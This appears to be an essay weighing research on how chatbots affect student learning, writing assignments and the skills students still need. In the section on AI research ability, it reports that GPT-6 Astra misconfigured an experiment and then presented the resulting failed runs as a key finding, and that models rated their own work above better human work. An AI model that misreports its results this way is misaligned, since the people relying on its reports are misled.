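In May 2025 the journal *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* published a meta-analysis of 51 studies that compared students who used ChatGPT with students who did not, and reported a "large positive impact" on learning performance. According to TechSpot, nearly half a million people read the paper and more than 500 other publications cited it. Nearly a year later the publisher, Springer Nature, retracted it because "discrepancies" in the analysis had undermined confidence in the results. The authors had not answered the publisher's messages about the retraction.

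Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, told reporters that the paper seemed to combine very poor studies with others too different to compare. He also doubted that researchers could have run, reviewed and published dozens of good studies so soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The retraction means that this estimate of ChatGPT's benefit can't be relied on, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT harms learning.

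Good studies are scarce. Riley reports that a Stanford review of research on AI in schools found more than 800 studies, of which about 20 gave credible evidence of cause and effect. The others may still help describe how pupils use AI or what they think of it, but schools can't use them to determine whether AI will help their pupils learn more.

Contractor and Reyes used stricter criteria, pooling only randomised experiments with at least 50 students, a comparison group without AI, and a test that everyone took without help. Fourteen experiments besides their own met these conditions, and the average effect was a gain of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). That is sizeable for education research, where the median effect across 747 randomised trials is 0.10 SD.

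The average combines very different results, though. Where the table gives two figures, the second is for another version of the tool, another experiment or another test.

| Students | Subject and use of AI | Effect on unaided test (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 95 undergraduates | Construction engineering; AI with set prompts / AI used freely | +0.86 / +0.09 |
| 187 dental students, China | Operating skills; ChatGPT added to videos | +0.67 |
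| 70 dental students, Cyprus | Radiation biology; ChatGPT instead of a literature search | +0.52 |
| 110 medical students, China | Orthopaedics; ChatGPT instead of other internet sources | +0.40 |
| 176 university students, Germany | Programming; ChatGPT during practice, two experiments | +0.25 / +0.42 |
| 334 university students, Berlin | Economics; AI tutor throughout / after ten minutes' reading | +0.34 / +0.13 |
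| 1,423 pupils, Sierra Leone | Maths; Gemini in teachers' lessons | +0.26 |
| 759 pupils, Nigeria | English; chatbot practice, project test / school exam | +0.24 / +0.21 |
| 349 pupils, China | Physics; three kinds of AI feedback on homework | +0.03 to +0.21 |
| 69 children aged 10 to 17 | Programming; AI code generator, same-day test / a week later | −0.05 / +0.41 |
| 572 university students, Nottingham | Esperanto; ChatGPT / ChatGPT with written advice | +0.04 / −0.12 |
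| 275 university students, Munich | Programming; ChatGPT / a tutor that guides | −0.01 / −0.07 |
| 77 medical interns, China | Children's heart disease; ChatGPT-assisted teaching | −0.07 |
| 839 pupils, Turkey | Maths; plain GPT-4 / GPT-4 that gives hints | −0.19 / −0.01 |

The three largest gains come from studies with fewer than 200 students, where chance affects the results more. Contractor and Reyes also combined the results within each study before averaging across studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones, which hides some of the conflicting results. By a rough calculation, the Turkish trial therefore counts as a loss of about 0.06 SD, although pupils with the plain chatbot lost 0.19 SD.

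All fourteen experiments measured learning with an exam or a similar test, and Contractor and Reyes list none that had students write an unaided essay. None followed students who routinely handed their homework to a chatbot for many months, as pupils did in China. The average of 0.19 SD fairly summarises what happens when researchers or teachers organise short-term use of AI, but it can't be applied to students who use ChatGPT on their own to meet a deadline.

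Reviews can also disagree because they cover different tools. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* finds "substantial learning gains across all studies" in its table of AI tutoring platforms. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) warns, against the company's commercial interest, that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT can damage critical thinking when students use them without teaching support. Both conclusions could be right, since a tutoring platform and a general chatbot give students different opportunities to avoid work.

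Subject and length do little to explain why studies' results differ. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found no reliable difference by discipline, duration, type of task, AI platform or model version. Studies that match on all five can still differ in whether students copied the AI's answers.

### Design choices that can turn a gain into a loss

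Whether a study finds a gain depends most on whether students still have AI when researchers measure the result. In an experiment described by Contractor and Reyes, children learning to program with a code generator did 1.67 SD better during training than those without one. On the first test without the tool, they did 0.05 SD worse than the other group. If the researchers had stopped after the training, they would have reported a very large gain.

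Study time matters almost as much. Suppose AI lets a student learn 20% more per hour, but she finishes a four-hour assignment in two. In a laboratory session of fixed length, she would learn 20% more than classmates without AI. At home she would learn 40% less, because she would learn only as much in two hours with AI as in 2.4 hours without it. The gain at Middlebury came from a session of fixed length, and the loss in China came from homework that pupils could finish early.

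Many experiments also test a tool that students would not find for themselves. Researchers have added teachers' hints, blocked answers until the student has tried the problem, or shown explanations prepared in advance. These results are useful to a school that wants to buy or build such a tool, but they are much less informative about an off-the-shelf chatbot, which will write the whole essay if a student asks.

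What the comparison group does can change a study's result, even when the AI group learns the same amount. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an admission test for graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. Its main finding is that AI and human tutoring led to equivalent gains. If students gained six points with either kind of tutor and two without one, a study that compared AI only with human tutors would find no effect, while one that compared it with no tutoring would find a gain of four points. The English pupils who remembered less with a chatbot were compared with pupils who took notes, which is also a demanding comparison.

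### A chatbot that gives answers and one that gives hints

The clearest test of how a tool's design affects learning took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 four 90-minute maths sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths curriculum. They reported the study in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

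In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes, within the limits of the timetable, to practise with their textbook and notes, with a plain version of GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints.

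The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* includes the instructions for both versions. One practice problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. The plain version was given the problem and instructions to tutor the student and follow their requests carefully. When a student asked for the answer, it usually gave a full solution.

The hint version also received the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. It had instructions to ask what the pupil had tried, to give only enough help to get the pupil moving again, and never to provide the full solution. A stuck pupil might get a question about the slopes of parallel lines. She would then have to work out that the slope is 2/3, put it into *y* − 3 = (2/3)(*x* + 2), and simplify to 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0. If she thought the slope was 2, the tool would explain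 that she had to rearrange the equation first.

The table shows average scores, adjusted for pupils' earlier grades and other differences.

| Practised with | Score on practice problems | Score on exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4 that gave hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Pupils with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group in practice and 17% worse in the exam. The exam loss was a fall of 5.4 percentage points from a low average, or about 0.19 SD. Judging by the published standard error, the true loss could be from about 1 to 10 points.

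The hint version more than doubled pupils' practice scores but made almost no difference to their exam scores. The estimate is precise enough that a gain of more than about two points is unlikely. So the safeguards prevented most of the loss, but pupils didn't learn more from the practice.

Pupils misjudged how well they had done. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less than the others, and those with hints thought they had done significantly better in the exam. Knowledge at Wharton reports that even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

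### Copying or wrong answers?

GPT-4 was poor at this kind of maths in 2023. Bastani and colleagues asked the plain version for the answer to each practice problem ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. Pupils could therefore have done badly in the exam because they had learned wrong methods from the chatbot.

The researchers think copying is the better explanation. When the chatbot tended to use a wrong method on a practice problem, pupils did worse on that problem but not measurably worse on the matching exam problem. The chatbot's arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although high school pupils should have found the arithmetic errors easier to catch. Pupils' messages fit this explanation too. Those with the plain chatbot most often just asked for the answer, while many of those whose chatbot gave hints offered their own attempts,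 and did so more as the term went on.

This leaves some doubt about how much harm a more accurate chatbot would do. For practice problems on which GPT-4 made no mistakes, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Current models rarely get school maths wrong. If copying is the problem, a better model gives pupils even less reason to think for themselves, but this trial can't show that directly.

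The hint version withheld the answer, but it also had the correct answer and teachers' advice about common mistakes, which the other version lacked. The trial shows that these features together prevented most of the loss, but it doesn't show that withholding answers would be enough.

Its other condition, supervision, is harder to reproduce. A teacher and a staff member in the classroom made sure that pupils used nothing else. A university could give the student with the 1807 paper a history tutor that only asks questions, but she could still open ChatGPT in another tab.

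### Telling students how to use AI

A school can also teach students to use the tool differently, without changing the tool itself. Students may already know that the way they use it matters. When Contractor and Reyes asked Middlebury students how AI affects learning, 69% of those whose answers could be classified said that it depends on how people use it. Advice is therefore more likely to help if it gives students something specific to do.

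Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, gave some students a fixed sequence of requests to make to an AI tool. All participants first studied the same slides on construction. Some then reviewed the slides, some asked the tool whatever they liked, and some used it in five steps: clarify, organise, integrate, differentiate and correct. For example, a student following the steps would ask for the core meaning of a concept in two or three sentences, then for its most important points in order, then for a real example.

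Students who followed the steps scored about two to three points higher out of 18 on questions that required explanation, but no better on multiple-choice questions. Students who used the AI freely did about as well as those who reread the slides.

Hou and colleagues based the steps on the theory that people learn by selecting, organising and connecting ideas. But in the sample requests, the AI picks the key points and puts them in order, so it does much of that work for the student. Students may have gained because they got a more complete explanation rather than because they did more thinking. A history student could use the same steps to learn what mercantilism was without practising how to judge Williams's use of it.

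*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two experiments in a compulsory econometrics course at a Chilean university, where about 300 students had access to a chatbot built from the course materials. Before the midterm, a randomly chosen third received three messages encouraging them to use it. The share who had used it rose by 11 percentage points, but midterm scores did not improve.

Before the final exam, about half the students received three emails explaining how to learn with generative AI. The emails suggested working through problems step by step, asking for practice questions and feedback, and checking the answers. These students scored 0.21 SD higher than the rest and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass. As in the construction experiment, the gain was in written answers and not in multiple-choice questions.

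This result is encouraging because three emails cost almost nothing, but the size of the gain is a little surprising. The emails raised the share of students who used the chatbot like a tutor by only ten percentage points. If those students accounted for the whole gain, each would have had to improve by about 2 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. The emails probably helped in other ways too, perhaps by getting students to do more practice questions, and some of the gain may be due to chance.

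Two other experiments found no gain. Contractor and Reyes describe a study by Franco and colleagues (2026), in which students at the University of Nottingham had a short Esperanto lesson and about 20 minutes of practice. Some could use ChatGPT, and some of those also received brief written advice on using it to learn. The advice made students paste fewer questions into ChatGPT but didn't raise their exam scores. Students with ChatGPT also attempted fewer practice questions than those without it, and advice on how to ask for help can't make up for the missed practice.

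Bassner and colleagues (2026) gave programming students in Munich a 90-minute exercise. One group used ChatGPT, another used Iris, an AI tutor designed to guide them, and a third had no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither learned more. Students who used Iris learned no more than those who used ChatGPT. The researchers had to exclude nearly 40% of the 452 students assigned, which makes the comparison less reliable.

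Contractor and Reyes count six experiments that steered students towards using the same tool better, including the English experiment that required some pupils to take notes. Steering raised later test scores in four of the six, by about 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The largest gain came from a study of only 95 students. Steering seems worth trying, but neither advice nor a specially designed tutor reliably produces learning.

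### Course tutors with opposite results

Results also differ among longer trials in real courses. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), university teachers designed their own ways of using AI in their classes. Most of the tests were supervised paper exams. Compared with earlier classes, scores rose by 0.32 SD more in the classes with AI than in those without it (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

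*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026) reports a randomised trial with 30 instructors at one US university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

One of the two trials used final grades, which may include homework, attendance or group projects, while the 19-university trial used exam scores that teachers had not adjusted to fit a curve. But students with an AI tutor would normally do better on homework, so the choice of measure does not easily explain a fall in overall grades.

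The trials may also differ in how far teachers built AI into their teaching. Teachers in the 19-university trial chose the AI's purpose. In Sierra Leone, where maths scores rose by 0.26 SD, teachers used Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. This explanation would fit the result in Chile, where students gained from advice on how to use a chatbot but not from encouragement to use one. It is still a guess, because no trial has compared the same tutor built into lessons and offered as an extra. Researchers from Google, which makes Gemini, were also involved in the Sierra Leone trial.

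### Letting students use AI only after a draft

Many teachers would like students to write a draft first and use AI afterwards. The student with the 1807 paper would then have to choose a claim and find out where her argument fails before a chatbot could do either for her. This adds little work for the teacher, and the student loses only the time AI would have saved on the draft.

The evidence for writing first and using AI afterward is indirect. In one experiment, students who wrote for two hours before revising with ChatGPT learned about as much as those who revised alone. In another, adults who rewrote a letter and then saw an AI version wrote better letters later. Neither experiment had a group that used AI from the start, so neither can show that the order mattered.

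The economics experiment in Berlin compared early with late access to an AI tutor and found no evidence that waiting helps. According to Contractor and Reyes, students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than students with only the textbook. Those who had to read alone for ten minutes first scored 0.13 SD higher, a difference that could be due to chance. But these students were studying for a test they had to take themselves. A delay might do more for students who would otherwise have AI write their essay.

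Teachers can also limit how much AI text students may submit. The Boston classes allowed up to half, and students used far less. This suggests that students can follow such a rule, but without a comparison group or an unaided test, we can't tell whether it helps them learn. When students write at home, teachers have to trust them about both the order of the work and the amount of AI text.

*Prober.ai* (Bi, Wei and Zhou, 2026) describes a prototype that tries to make students think through their argument before they get help revising it. A student pastes in her essay, and the tool asks four questions about her claim, her reasoning, the opposing view and the limits of her argument. For the paper on the 1807 abolition of the slave trade, it might ask why falling sugar profits would have changed votes in Parliament. She has to write a defence before she can see any suggestions for revision.

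The software first checks that the defence has at least 18 words, contains a word such as "because" or "therefore", and shares some words with the question. An AI model then judges whether the defence addresses the point. After two failed attempts, the software accepts a shorter defence if it is a genuine effort.

Bi and colleagues write that effort therefore "provably" comes before help. That claim is too strong, since a student could ask another chatbot for 18 words with a "because" in them. The tool's questions are close to what a good teacher would ask, and a student who wants to improve might get a lot from them. To find out whether the questions teach students to argue, researchers would have to compare the next essays those students write unaided with those of students who had not used the tool.

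### Checking notes, or watching students write

Some teachers ask students to hand in their notes, an outline and earlier drafts as well as the paper. This makes it more trouble to have AI do the work, and it lets a teacher comment on a weak claim before the student builds an essay on it. The comments could help the student learn, but handing in the extra documents probably won't by itself. A student can also ask AI for rough notes and a clumsy first draft as easily as for a finished essay.

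Software that records every keystroke is harder to fool, though a student can still retype an AI essay. It also monitors students while they work, which some will find intrusive. Either way, checking the records takes the teacher time. Spending ten minutes on each of 60 students' notes and drafts takes ten hours, not including marking. None of the experiments described here measured whether students learn more when they have to submit such records.

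Supervised writing is a more direct solution. If students write in class without AI, the teacher knows whose work it is and can see what they can do alone. Supervised writing also gives students who would otherwise delegate a reason to read, as in the model by Contractor and Reyes. Older Chinese pupils, who did more supervised work, had smaller losses, which is consistent with this, although they also differed in other ways.

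Students can't find Williams and Drescher, read them and change their minds in an hour of class. A teacher who replaces the research paper with a timed essay therefore protects practice in writing but gives up practice in research. As a compromise, students could research at home, with or without AI, and then write in class from a page of their own notes. Timed writing also disadvantages slow writers, some disabled students and people working in a second language, so a fair version needs extra time and separate arrangements.

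The supervision also has to be effective. At Middlebury, some students used forbidden help on the first test even with two proctors in each room.

### Asking students to explain their work

In an oral defence, the student explains her paper and answers questions about it. A teacher might ask why she trusted one set of trade figures over another, or what would make her change her mind. She can do well even if she used AI for the paper, provided she understands the argument. An oral defence therefore serves more to reward students for knowing what they have written than to catch cheats.

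*What's Old Is New* (2026) describes a test of a similar change in a ten-week university probability course, and its subtitle reports that small-group tutorials improved learning. One group of students still handed in weekly homework, but it was ungraded, and their performance in the tutorials counted toward the course grade instead. The other students were graded on written homework and advised that using AI would probably hurt their exam results.

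This experiment measured learning as well as cheating, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the new grading. Students in the comparison group could skip their weekly class, and those who did spent less time on the subject than students in the tutorials. The tutorials also provided discussion and practice in explaining, which might have helped even before AI existed. Defending a historical claim also differs from solving a probability problem, which usually has one right answer, because the student has to show that she has weighed the evidence.

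The main drawback is the staff time required. Meeting each of 60 students for ten minutes takes ten hours per assignment, plus the time to arrange the meetings. Seeing students in groups of four for half an hour would reduce that to seven and a half hours, but a quiet student could then let the others answer. Some students also know their subject well but freeze when questioned, so a teacher who grades the conversation needs to give them practice first.

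## Do students still need these skills?

Students will probably need some of these skills less, such as formatting references and writing routine summaries. Among the rest, the practical case is strongest for learning to judge evidence and decide what to claim, because the best AI models still make serious mistakes in both. That case may weaken within a few years if AI improves, but some reasons for learning to write and argue don't depend on how good AI becomes.

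### The case that the loss doesn't matter

New tools have made skills unnecessary before. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and nobody worries about it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, applies the same reasoning to chatbots. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann et al., 2026) quotes him as saying, "We adapted to calculators and changed what we tested for in math class". He calls AI a more extreme version of that change, with more extreme benefits. The paper also cites a *Scientific American* article in which Michael Crow and others call AI the calculator of the twenty-first-century classroom.

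AI will also be available at work. If graduates have a chatbot whenever they write a report, an unaided essay tests them under conditions they may never face again. On this view, schools should have students use AI a great deal to prepare them for their jobs.

Students could also spend the time AI saves them on harder tasks. A student who doesn't need a week to draft her paper on Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807 could compare it with Denmark's. Reformers made the same promise about calculators in the 1970s.

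Joe Cruz, who chairs the philosophy department at Williams College, goes further and questions the essay itself. In a September 2026 *New York Times* article, which Coyne (2026) discusses in *Tuesday*, he asks whether writing is central to thinking at all. In a passage that Taibbi (2026) quotes in *Writing is Good (He Said Controversially)*, he calls the evidence for treating writing as the highest form of thought "thin at best". Cruz lets students use AI on their papers as long as they can defend them in person. So he still sees a need for reasoning, but thinks students can learn it through conversation.

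The argument that students no longer need a skill because everyone has AI works only if a graduate with AI but without the skill does as well as one with both. Suppose two graduates work at a museum and each has to write a display about a local merchant who traded in slaves. Both have the same AI tool, but only one has learned to weigh sources. If their displays are equally accurate and interesting, the training had no practical use in that job. If the trained graduate's display is better, everyone having AI is no reason to stop teaching the skill.

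### What happened with calculators

In the 1970s, some teachers feared that calculators would leave children unable to count if the batteries died. Voinea and colleagues later reviewed four meta-analyses of calculators and other computer tools in maths teaching. The average effects on calculation, understanding and problem solving were small to moderate and mostly positive, with no general loss of skill.

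Pupils who practised with calculators and then took tests without them gained little, but they didn't lose anything. In the Turkish trial, though, pupils who had practised with a plain chatbot did worse in the exam. So even within mathematics, the good results with calculators don't extend to a tool that gives complete solutions.

Pupils gained much more from calculators when the curriculum was built around the devices, for example to explore mathematical ideas, than when they used them for drills or to check their answers. But Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart, in the earliest of the four analyses (1986), found that sustained calculator use in grade 4 appeared to hold back average pupils' basic skills. Children of that age are still learning the arithmetic that a calculator does for them.

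Voinea and colleagues explain the generally good results by dividing a task into three stages: setting up the problem, working it out and interpreting the result. A calculator does only the working out. Friends who use one to split a restaurant bill still have to know which numbers to add and what to divide by. A language model can do all three stages, and its answer reads as though someone has already interpreted it.

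Voinea and colleagues are nevertheless fairly hopeful about AI in education, partly because four meta-analyses from 2025 found moderate to large gains in achievement. One of those is the ChatGPT analysis that Springer Nature retracted.

The time calculators saved benefited pupils most when teachers had planned something better for them to do with it. AI users in the Chinese county studied less overall, so they can't have put all the time they saved into harder schoolwork. But students at Middlebury, who couldn't leave early, did spend some of it on reading. The Jerusalem Post's *Writing with AI demands more thought from students, not less, study finds* reports a more hopeful result, but the benefit depends on training students to use AI effectively.

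### An essay has no answer key

A calculator gives the same answer a pupil would get by doing the sum correctly by hand. Dividing 4,200 by 12 gives 350 either way, and the pupil can check the answer by multiplying 350 by 12.

The student with the 1807 paper has no fixed answer to find. Her claim can change as she reads, and another careful student might reach a different one from the same books. If AI writes the paper, its conclusion may not be the one she would have reached. To check it properly, she would have to read and weigh the sources, which is most of the work she was trying to avoid.

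Some parts of the assignment, such as formatting footnotes to a style guide, are more like arithmetic because the result is either right or wrong. Many work emails and forms also require few decisions. Comparing AI to a calculator is fair for this kind of writing, and a student who never learns to do it without AI may not miss much.

### How good is AI at research?

AI models can now do much of the work of research, some of it better than leading experts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. In METR's original tests, the length of task the leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable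 Tasks* (2026).

Designing a study, one of the skills students practise least on paper, is among those at which AI has improved most. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which were which. They judged GPT-4's designs better than his only 9% of the time. Almost all models released since January 2026 have beaten him. 杨 (2026), in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a Chinese news report on the test, puts GPT-6.2 Astra's win rate at 93%.

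The models did worse at choosing what to study. Only one, Claude Fable 5.1, proposed questions that graders found clearly more valuable than Snyder's. But the doctoral students didn't consistently agree on which questions were good, so it is hard to say how a model could improve. Hall and Myers wonder whether people value a research question partly because a person thought of it.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried a task closer to a literature essay. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. He checked the result himself and with other AI tools and found no major errors. But when he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, the model wrote confident readings that didn't reflect what Auden had said about the poem. It fixed the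 problem in minutes once he pointed it out.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on the work its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 scored about 82% on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the work over to the model. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

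In an earlier round of these tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had GPT-6 Astra run a small experiment on other AI models. Astra set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A history student would make the same kind of mistake if she searched half an archive and concluded that nobody in the other half had signed a petition. Epoch has, however, partly automated one job, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try.

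AI is weaker at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents could discover a technique as useful as one that researchers had recently invented for training AI. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that the researchers' technique did.

These tests mostly compare AI with professional researchers, and an ordinary graduate might well do worse than the models. They show that experts can still improve on AI's work, but not that three years of writing essays would enable a student to do the same.

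### Does knowing the subject help people catch AI's mistakes?

The most common reply to people like Altman is that students need to know a subject to judge what AI tells them about it. That is plausible, but no study found so far tests it directly. Researchers could plant errors in an AI-written essay, give it to people who know different amounts about the subject, and count how many errors each person finds.

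The closest large study is Evans (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI had generated from their own papers. Senior social scientists gave the lowest ratings. Evans thinks they had good reason, because the models did worst in fields with competing theories, where researchers have to interpret evidence in context. But scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, and a low rating doesn't show that a scientist found a mistake.

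Knowing a subject doesn't help people catch errors if they don't check the text. Even simple arithmetic errors by the chatbot lowered pupils' practice scores in the Turkish trial, and expert reviewers have overlooked invented references.

Good prose can make checking seem unnecessary. In *More polished, not necessarily more learned* (Tärning, Tjøstheim and Wallin, 2025), first-year computer science students in Sweden rated one another's reports while studying the same topics for an exam. They didn't know which reports AI had drafted and couldn't identify them more often than chance would predict, but they thought those reports were better written. The researchers didn't ask them to look for errors, so the study doesn't show whether readers miss AI's mistakes.

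But it weakens one of Cruz's arguments. He was reassured that he never suspected AI of writing the substance of a student's paper. A philosophy professor is probably a better judge than a first-year student, but his lack of suspicion is weak evidence that the students did the thinking, and their live defences would be better evidence.

### When AI checks AI

Even if knowledge helps people find mistakes, AI may soon find more of them than most graduates could, and it may already do so in work that a computer can test. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote and reviewed 936 studies over twelve weeks. The agents checked results reliably when they could run the code behind them. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

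Much of the checking in a history paper is also fairly mechanical, such as finding out whether page 84 of a book contains a certain trade figure. A student who checks her footnotes with a good AI tool may well catch more errors than one who checks them by hand.

AI is less dependable when nobody can test the answer automatically. In Evans's study, the AI evaluators' ratings agreed only weakly with the scientists'. METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. In Epoch's November tests, models rated their own output above better work by people, which is a serious fault in a model used to check work.

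These weaknesses may not last. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests they scored to be useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing them, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A pupil who is 12 now will probably look for her first graduate job in the mid-2030s, and her school shouldn't assume that AI will still be poor at judging arguments then.

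If AI becomes the better judge, it will often make sense to rely on it, as people rely on doctors. A student would still have to decide what to ask, what counts as a good answer and what to do when two tools disagree. That takes some knowledge of the subject, but perhaps much less than a history degree provides.

### Making up one's own mind

People also have to make decisions as citizens. Suppose a town votes on whether to remove a statue of a slave trader. A voter could ask a chatbot what to think, and its answer might be reasonable. But if thousands of her neighbours adopt the same answer, they will all share any mistake in it. When people reach their views separately, some of their mistakes cancel out.

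Some evidence suggests that AI narrows the range of ideas. Evans found that models that don't reason before answering produced a "hivemind" of similar suggestions. Reasoning models produced more varied suggestions, but none of them generated, without prompting, the idea that something might have no effect. People suggest this more readily.

But voters have always borrowed opinions from newspapers, parties and relatives, and most haven't written an essay since they left school. A chatbot that explains both sides could leave a voter better informed than a relative would. Showing that democracy needs the research paper would require evidence that writing such papers makes people more independent later, and none of the experiments described here measured that.

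In *Who Is Left Out if We Stop Writing?*, McKenzie (2026) argues that writing gives everyone a voice. A student who dislikes speaking in class can still put a complete argument on paper, and Cruz's preference for conversation could leave that student worse off. In *I'm a College Professor Too; I'll Take Joe Cruz's Bait*, Downes (2026) doubts that the two sides disagree as much as they think, since conversation also requires people to put words together. He thinks people can learn to think without text.

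Cruz is a little harsh in calling the evidence "thin". Pedro (2026), in *Does writing really help us think?*, replies that the research is more nuanced, and that the average gains are modest but real. But the experiments behind those gains mostly compared writing with ordinary schoolwork, not with hours of discussion led by a philosophy professor. Cruz could be right that his seminars teach reasoning as well as essays do, at least for students who have already learned to write.

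### Skills that depend on other skills

In *Education isn't working* (Christodoulou, 2025), Daisy Christodoulou, who works on writing assessment, argues that having students use AI heavily in class to prepare them for work would leave them less able to do well in jobs that use it. The aim at work is to finish a task efficiently, whether or not the worker learns anything. Employers also have little reason to pay for a task that technology has made easy for everyone. They will pay for complex skills, but these build on simpler ones, so a student who skips the early stages may later struggle with work that AI can't do.

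However, schools can be wrong about which skills have to come first. Engineers didn't become worse at engineering when they stopped learning slide rules. Perhaps a student could learn to weigh Williams against Drescher by criticising ten AI essays instead of writing one of her own.

No study has followed students through a whole education to test whether they still need these skills. In the patent experiment, only the senior lawyers learned from AI's drafts, which is a reason for caution. The calculator studies don't settle the question, because they don't show what happens to children who never learn arithmetic. Dropping essays from the age of 12 would be a much more drastic change than allowing calculators was in 1980.

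### Learning that needs no use

People play chess although computers play it better, and they run although cars are faster. A student may likewise find it worthwhile to understand why Parliament acted in 1807, to write exactly what she means, or to change her mind because of something she found in an archive, and better AI doesn't make any of these less worthwhile.

People value research and writing for their own sake, but that isn't enough to justify every assignment. Some students will never enjoy writing history papers, and the same hours could go to music or carpentry, which people also value for their own sake. The argument better supports having every student write a few papers properly than requiring ten a year, because students can't easily know whether they value this kind of work until they have done some of it themselves.

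Some skills have more of one kind of value than the other. Hardly anyone formats footnotes for pleasure, so once software does it reliably there is little reason to teach it. Searching a catalogue is mainly useful, though some people love it. Writing good sentences may lose much of its market value and still be worth learning. Weighing evidence and choosing a claim have both kinds of value for now. A teacher who sets the 1807 paper only because employers want those skills will have to reconsider it each time the models improve. She still has a reason to set it, however good the models get, if she also wants her students to know what it is like to work out an answer for themselves.
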